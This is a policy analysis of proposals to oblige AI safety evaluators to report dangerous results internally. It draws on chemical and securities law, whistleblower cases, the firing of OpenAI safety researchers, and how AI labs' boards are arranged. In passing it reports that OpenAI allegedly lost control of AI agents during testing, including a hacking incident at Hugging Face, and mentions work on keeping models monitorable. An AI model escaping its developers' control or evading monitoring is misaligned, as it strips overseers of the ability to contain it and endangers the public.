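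Even serious events could generate many reports. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). At 20 minutes each, those events alone would take a director 27 hours. Governments will have the same difficulty with the reports they receive. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), lists how to sort information about AI incidents among the early choices that will shape California's law for years.

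### The duty that chemical companies' staff already have

US law already requires some people without a professional licence to report danger. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, those who make, process or distribute a chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty applies even if nobody has broken a law or been hurt.

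The EPA applies this duty to individual officers and employees as well as to companies. It considers employees to have met their own duty once they have told a designated supervisor everything relevant, provided the company has publicised a procedure for such reports and follows it. The procedure must explain what to report, how to report it, and the civil and criminal penalties for failing to do so. It must also ensure that people who report are told what happened next. The company normally has 30 days to inform the EPA.

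Managers cannot easily avoid the duty by staying ignorant. EPA guidance (2003) treats a company as having the information as soon as any employee "capable of appreciating the significance" has it. It also warns that "intentional avoidance of information" does not release anyone from the duty.

This would suit a junior evaluator fairly well. The evaluator with the unclear trial would only have to send the full results to the safety officer, not judge the officer's reply. But nobody would then have to press the officer, and 30 days is too long when a launch is ten days away. Toxicologists also have established ways to judge whether a chemical is harmful, while AI evaluators are still working out how to interpret many of their tests.

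### Who could punish silence

Lawyers who break the rules can lose the right to practise. An accounting firm must register with the PCAOB to audit listed companies, and the PCAOB can revoke that registration or bar accountants from working for registered firms. Safety staff have no licence or registration to lose, so a law would need a different penalty.

The simplest way to enforce the duty is dismissal, since a company could write the duty into its employment contracts without waiting for a legislature. But managers are unlikely to dismiss an evaluator for keeping an awkward trial from the board if they would rather not have heard about it themselves. After a scandal, they might use the same clause to blame a junior employee who had known about the trial. A committee of independent directors would judge these cases better than the managers, though it would still depend on the company for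 the facts.

A voluntary professional code would carry weaker penalties, because someone expelled from a professional society could keep the same job. Evaluators could still use the code to agree on what to do with an unclear result, which would provide a standard for a trigger based on a competent evaluator's judgement. A government could later require a registered evaluator to sign each safety report. Losing registration would then matter, and evaluators would gain some of the power auditors have, since a company could not publish the report without a signature. The registration body would have to decide who was competent in a field where the methods change every few months.

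California's attorney general is currently the closest thing to an enforcer, as the only official who can seek penalties under SB 53. LawAI warned that the office has no clear mandate to act on a danger that doesn't involve a violation of law.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has tried to get around this with older, broader laws. In September 2026 his office opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the company for public nuisance and for breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. If the court accepts these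 claims, the state will be able to punish some dangerous conduct that SB 53 misses.

California has had difficulty getting the facts. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, Barmann reports.

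An investigator needs employees to talk, but if the state could fine them for not having spoken earlier, their lawyers would probably advise them to say nothing. A law that penalised silence would therefore have to protect people who report late, at least until an investigation has begun.

A federal regulator could handle classified test results and build more expertise than fifty state offices. Congress could also let it bar people from safety jobs without requiring a licence for those jobs, just as US courts can bar people who commit securities fraud from serving as officers or directors of listed companies. But Congress has not created such a regulator, and the SEC's record under Part 205 suggests that a new regulator might rarely use its powers against individuals.

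The remaining option is to fine only the company. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is too low for this to work well, because postponing a launch could easily cost a large developer more. The California Assembly analysis shows that an earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

Larger fines would work better if the law copied the EPA's rule about what a company knows. The company would become liable once a competent evaluator had seen the dangerous result, so managers would have a strong reason to make evaluators report such results and to read the reports. This seems a better basis for enforcement than fining junior staff. Fines on individuals worked well in Schmolke and Utikal's laboratory game, but an evaluator looking at nine successes against five does not know whether anything is wrong. Personal penalties are easier to justify for people who destroy or falsify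 results, and for a senior safety officer who hides a report.

### Who would be bound

SB 53's definition of a covered employee is too vague for a duty with personal penalties. A computer security worker who was unsure whether it applied to them could be penalized for not reporting. A law creating the duty could instead require each company to keep a list of the jobs that carry it, starting with those that involve running dangerous-capability tests, investigating incidents or approving safety documents, and to tell everyone who holds one.

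Companies would have some reason to keep that list short. When the SEC was writing Part 205, a group of 77 law firms warned that lawyers might limit their involvement in some matters to avoid the rule. The Investment Company Institute, which represents investment funds, predicted that some fund managers would reduce or end their lawyers' role in preparing filings. An AI company could similarly move its tests to a "research" team whose members are not on the list. To discourage this, the law could hold the company responsible for what *any* competent employee knew, while applying the personal duty only to people on the list.

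The duty might also not cover staff abroad. LawAI notes that California's whistleblower protections apply only to employment contracts governed by California law, and a duty built on the same code would presumably have the same limit. A developer could then move the tests most likely to produce reportable findings to London. A rule that applied to any model sold in the United States would be harder to avoid, though American officials would still struggle to penalise an evaluator who lived in Britain.

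The risk of personal fines might keep some people out of safety jobs. No study seems to have measured this, and lawyers are a poor guide because they have little to fear from a rule the SEC has never used against them. A machine-learning engineer can often choose between testing a model for dangers and making it more capable. If only the testing job carried a risk of fines, some careful people would choose the other, especially those who worry most about misjudging an unclear result.

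How many evaluators the duty drove away would depend mainly on what it demanded. Evaluators would have little reason to leave if they could satisfy it by sending a page of results to a named officer. They might well prefer to work on something else if they had to estimate the number of deaths correctly and could lose a year's salary for getting it wrong.

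## What happens to people who report, and whether boards act

An evaluator deciding whether to report will probably worry more about losing their job than about a regulator's fine. Pacella cites a 2013 survey of thousands of American employees in which about 21% of those who reported misconduct experienced retaliation. Courts have not always accepted that a legal duty to report makes it harder for a company to justify firing someone for complying with it.

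### The lawyer who had no choice

Roger Balla was the in-house lawyer at Gambro, an Illinois company that sold kidney dialysis equipment made by a German affiliate. In July 1985 the affiliate warned that some dialysers, the filters that clean a patient's blood, did not perform as their packaging stated. Balla told Gambro's president to reject them because they broke federal rules. The president rejected them, but later agreed to take them for a customer who bought only on price. Balla said he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale. Gambro fired him in September. He reported the shipment to the Food and Drug Administration the next day, and the agency seized it.

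Balla sued for $22 million. Illinois allows ordinary employees to sue if a company fires them for protecting the public, but in *Balla v. Gambro* (1991) the state's supreme court refused to extend this right to in-house lawyers. The court reasoned that the public was safe whether or not lawyers could sue, because Illinois already required lawyers to reveal a client's plans if this was necessary to prevent death or serious injury, so Balla had "no choice" but to report. It also feared that companies would confide less in their lawyers, and thought it unfair to make an employer pay for a lawyer's obedience to the profession's own rules.

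One judge, Charles Freeman, dissented. He thought it unrealistic to assume that lawyers would always obey a rule that could cost them their livelihood.

The decision should worry anyone drafting a reporting duty for safety staff. If Balla had been an engineer and made the same threat, he could probably have sued for retaliatory discharge. A statute that only requires evaluators to report would let a company argue that they also need no protection, because the law already requires them to report.

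California's supreme court took nearly the opposite view three years later, in *General Dynamics v. Superior Court*. It held that in-house lawyers may sue if a company fires them for doing what their ethical rules require, as long as they can make their case without breaching the client's confidence. On this reasoning, a mandatory duty to report strengthens a fired lawyer's claim. The ruling is more favorable to staff at the many AI companies based in California, but a legislature creating a new duty would be unwise to let the courts decide whether fired staff can sue.

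### The general counsel of Bio-Rad

Sanford Wadler had been general counsel of Bio-Rad, a California maker of laboratory equipment, for more than 20 years. In February 2013 he gave the audit committee a memo about possible bribery in the company's Chinese business. The committee had outside lawyers investigate, and they found no evidence of bribery. Bio-Rad fired Wadler that June.

At trial, Bio-Rad argued that Wadler had behaved badly at work and that his suspicions were unreasonable. Its evidence included a poor performance review dated before his dismissal, but computer data showed that the file was created about a month after it. The judge let Wadler use confidential legal communications to make his case, and a lawyer in his position could hardly have proved anything without them.

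In February 2017 the jury awarded Wadler $2.96 million in lost pay and $5 million in punitive damages. The Dodd-Frank Act doubled the lost pay, for a total of $10.92 million. The federal appeals court then took the verdict apart in 2019:

| Claim | What the appeals court decided | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | Bio-Rad won, because Wadler had not reported to the SEC before his dismissal | He lost the doubling, worth $2.96 million |
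| Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act | The jury instructions were wrong, because the foreign bribery law is a statute and not an SEC "rule or regulation" | The verdict on this claim fell and the claim went back to the trial court |
| California's law against dismissals that violate public policy | Wadler won | He kept the $7.96 million |

Wadler did well in the end, but mostly because of state law. The federal Act that made lawyers report up helped him much less. A lawyer can have a federal duty to report something without federal protection for reporting it, because Part 205 can require a lawyer to report a serious breach of almost any American law, while section 806 protects reports about a shorter list of frauds and SEC rules.

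Lawyers who go to the SEC to gain Dodd-Frank's protection may risk professional discipline. By Pacella's 2016 count, 18 states and the District of Columbia did not permit lawyers to make the outside disclosures that Part 205 allows. Lawyers there had to choose between possible discipline and weaker protection. Safety staff face no such discipline, but they do have confidentiality agreements, and a new duty could require them to make reports that the law does not protect. If a statute required evaluators to report broken promises in a safety framework but protected only reports of catastrophic risk, an evaluator who reported a skipped test might learn only after being fired that the report was not protected.

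### When finding problems is the job

Wadler was paid to notice legal violations, just as safety staff are paid to notice dangers. Some whistleblower laws do not clearly protect *duty speech*, which is raising a concern as part of one's ordinary job. Most whistleblowers do not face this difficulty.

In the best-known case on the subject, *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), Los Angeles deputy district attorney Richard Ceballos said his superiors had punished him for writing a memo saying that a police officer's sworn statement contained serious errors. The Supreme Court held that the constitutional right to free speech does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, which for Ceballos included writing such memos.

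That ruling does not govern private companies, but employers can make a similar argument under some employment laws. According to Ganz and Koch, they can claim that a safety researcher or red-teamer (someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses) was "merely doing their job". This protects the wrong people, because an accountant who comes across a dangerous test result and complains has made an unusual disclosure, while the evaluator who ran the test and reported it is treated as having done routine work. The argument still has some practical appeal. An evaluator may send managers bad news every week, and a company needs to be able to dismiss an evaluator whose work is poor without every old test report becoming evidence of retaliation.

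A duty to report up could make this worse, because it would make every report part of the job. Ganz and Koch want the law to state that reports made as part of the job receive the same protection as any other disclosure. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already applies whether or not disclosure is part of the employee's duties. SB 53 should be fairly safe on this point too, since it defines covered employees by their responsibility for risk, and a court that excluded reports made as part of the job would leave almost nobody protected.

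Under SB 497, a 2023 California law, courts presume retaliation if a company punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, including reports under section 1102.5. The company can rebut the presumption by giving a legitimate reason. Suppose the evaluator in the missing-trial case reports on 6 April 2027 and reasonably believes that the misleading system card breaks the law. The presumption would then cover any punishment through 5 July. A manager could avoid it by waiting until 6 July, but the evaluator could still sue.

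An evaluator who has to file several such reports a year would almost always be within 90 days of the last one. Companies would complain, with some justification, that they could never dismiss an evaluator without facing a presumption of retaliation. A narrower rule might apply the presumption only when an employee takes a report past the safety officer to the directors, which is when retaliation is most likely.

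### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the firings on 1 October. OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

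Two of them had worked on OpenAI's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. The company had let two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, so his job included discussing one of the company's worst failures with outsiders.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI: the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* gives a separate account for each body.

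- *Korbak* had tried to follow the company's policies on outside contacts, which it was still writing as the investigation went on. In a separate post, he said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.
- *Wang* had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which the department failed to do. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
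- *Balesni* was working with other AI companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. He said he had discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

The letter also denied that they had leaked material for an article The Information published on 1 September about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model. It asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to avoid making models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

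OpenAI replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also quotes an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and does not fire people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

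### What is in dispute

Nobody disputes that Korbak was METR's contact or that OpenAI has published no details of what any of the three did wrong. Most of the rest is contested. OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say it was writing them during the investigation. Korbak says the only reason OpenAI gave him was his contact with METR. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, OpenAI has not publicly linked the dismissals to METR. But NPR paraphrases the company as saying that the problem "went beyond" that kind of work, which suggests that such contact was at least part of the problem.

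An outsider can't settle this. A company has decent reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case, and some of the information may have been sensitive. But OpenAI could have given the three a written explanation privately. Balesni called the firing "pretextual" and invited OpenAI to write to them directly with specific concerns. If the company had to defend the dismissals in court, it would need to give a more specific explanation than it has so far.

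OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which promised an outside auditor, two days before news of the dismissals broke. Koch (2026) complains in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the company promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for doing so. Koch runs AIWI, which supports whistleblowers, and his two co-authors share his sympathies, so this is one side's argument. It still fairly describes how the dismissals must have looked to colleagues who also deal with evaluators.

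### Would a duty to report have covered them?

A duty to report up would mostly not cover the dispute, because it protects reports to particular people inside the company and the dispute is largely about contact with people outside it. The illustrative rule would have protected Korbak if he had sent the safety officer evidence that a public account of the Hugging Face incident was misleading, but it doesn't address telling METR the same thing. SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators, even those the company invited in, among the people to whom an employee may safely report.

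Balesni's case is closer to one that a reporting duty would cover, because he says he took his concern to directors. But he was worried that the industry was building models that humans cannot monitor, and he would have had a broken rule to report only if OpenAI had promised in its framework or another safety document not to do this. Wang, by her account, did not report a safety concern but promptly admitted her own mistake. A reporting duty would not excuse someone who really had misused an executive's email.

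A statute protecting anyone who answers questions from an evaluator the company has appointed would have helped Korbak more. It would extend Ganz and Koch's recommendation to protect people who assist a lawful investigation. Employees would then know that they could answer METR truthfully. The company would still need rules about which secrets employees must keep, but it would have to write them before the evaluator arrived.

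A formal duty might also have made the case easier to judge. If each researcher had sent dated reports and received written replies, a court could compare those dates with the start of OpenAI's investigation. Without such records, the argument depends on what people remember saying in meetings.

The three told the directors after being fired, which Part 205 also allows lawyers to do. The company and the research leader replied publicly, but none of the bodies the three had addressed did.

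### METR came back

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to cut METR off, but it did not. On 16 November the company announced that METR would be one of four outside organisations working inside it, alongside Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, disputes and discussions with employees. The last of these is roughly what the letter had asked for, since it should tell an employee in Korbak's position what he may say.

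The access is narrower than Altman promised in September. He had called "employee-like access" for evaluators a great idea, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of organisations and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. We cannot tell whether the dismissals were related to the narrower terms.

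OpenAI had already fired two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said he had earlier received a formal warning for sending board members a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. A former xAI engineer claims in a California lawsuit that the company fired him after he repeatedly warned about the safety and bias of its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. The courts have yet to test that claim.

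Aschenbrenner's account is the most relevant to a reporting duty because he says the company reprimanded him for taking his concerns to the board. Any such duty would have to come with an explicit ban on such reprimands.

### Who sits at the top

Reporting up also depends on people at the top being willing and able to overrule management. For financial reports, the law gives this job to the independent audit committee, which also recommends whether the audited accounts should go into the annual report. A company without a proper committee can lose its stock exchange listing.

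Nothing similar is compulsory for AI safety, and the companies have made very different arrangements.

OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman helped lead the committee and that it could only make recommendations. That September, Altman left the committee and it gained the authority to delay a release. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has chaired it since. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to stronger terms with the attorneys general of Delaware and California as part of a restructuring. The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can replace them. The committee can require safety measures up to and including halting a release.

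Anthropic instead tried to change who chooses the directors. Under the design it published in 2023, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors. They cannot stop a launch themselves, but they can replace the directors they elected. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Now that Anthropic is on Nasdaq, it also needs a normal audit committee, which may take up to a year from the listing to become fully independent.

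Google DeepMind has no separate board of this kind. Its Responsibility and Safety Council and its AGI Safety Council consist of insiders. Google's managers rank above both councils, and Alphabet's directors rank above the managers. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold more than half of Alphabet's votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, which ended the talks in 2021 without granting it.

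SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026. Elon Musk runs SpaceX and controls most of its votes, so its directors would find it hard to defy him for long. xAI's 2025 risk framework assigned particular risks to "owners" inside the company, which makes clear who should fix a problem but not who can overrule the chief executive.

| Body | Who appoints it | What it can stop | Who can remove its members |
|---|---|---|---|
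| Listed company's audit committee | The board, from its independent directors | Publication of the accounts, in practice; no power over products | The board, or shareholders at an election |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | The release of a model | The Foundation's board |
| Anthropic's board | Shareholders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anything management does | Whoever elected the director |
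| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Management | Releases, as long as senior managers agree | Management |
| SpaceX's board | Shareholders, which mostly means Musk | Anything management does | Musk, in effect |

On paper, OpenAI's committee is the best place to report a dangerous launch, because it can block a product and an audit committee cannot. But that power may be of little use when the danger arises before release, as it did in the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. If so, nobody could have reported the attack up the ladder in time. Someone might still have reported the earlier signs of escaped agents, which the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges OpenAI ignored or missed in the weeks before the attack.

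Audit committees also have backing that none of these bodies has, because an outside auditor can refuse to sign and the SEC can investigate if the committee and the chief executive disagree over the accounts. The members of OpenAI's committee could turn to two state attorneys general, but only if the dispute involved the terms OpenAI had agreed with them.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors have already tried to overrule a chief executive, Sam Altman. In November 2023 the non-profit's six-member board had complete legal control of the company. Its members were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

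The outside directors had begun to doubt what Altman told them. According to Keach Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter who wrote a book about Altman, Altman once told the board that a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the records and found approval for only one. On another occasion, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. The outside directors found out informally and by chance, when an employee stopped one of them on the way out of a board meeting and asked about it.

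That autumn, Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He later testified that much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He did not send the memo to Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the matter disappear. Part 205 similarly lets lawyers bypass the chief executive when reporting to that officer would be futile.

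On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They did not publish the memo or describe any incident. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, learned of the decision just before the public did and offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. By the following week, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return.

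Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. Fortune describes them as the three directors focused on the safety of very advanced AI, and Kokotajlo told the magazine that their removal helped convince him the culture had changed.

The episode is mixed evidence on whether directors act on staff concerns. The directors acted quickly on evidence from two of the most senior people in the company, but that evidence was mainly about Altman's honesty rather than about a dangerous model. WilmerHale, a law firm that the new board hired, reported in March 2024 that the old board had been within its rights, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It found that the decision came from a breakdown in trust and not from concerns about product safety. That conclusion may have been convenient for the new directors, who had by then kept Altman as chief executive, but the old board's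 own statement hadn't mentioned safety either.

The directors lost because they lacked the support of the people who could keep their decision in place. Employees were about to sell shares in a deal valuing OpenAI at around $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale at risk, and employees had seen no evidence to justify it. When WorldCom's directors dismissed their chief financial officer, they could point to false entries in the accounts, and the SEC sued the company within days. OpenAI's directors had no comparable rule to cite and no regulator to take over the case.

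A better record might have helped them a little. The missing approvals for GPT-4 were specific, and staff could have checked them. A dated report about them, with Altman's written reply, would have been much easier to show to 770 worried employees than a 52-page memo about his character.
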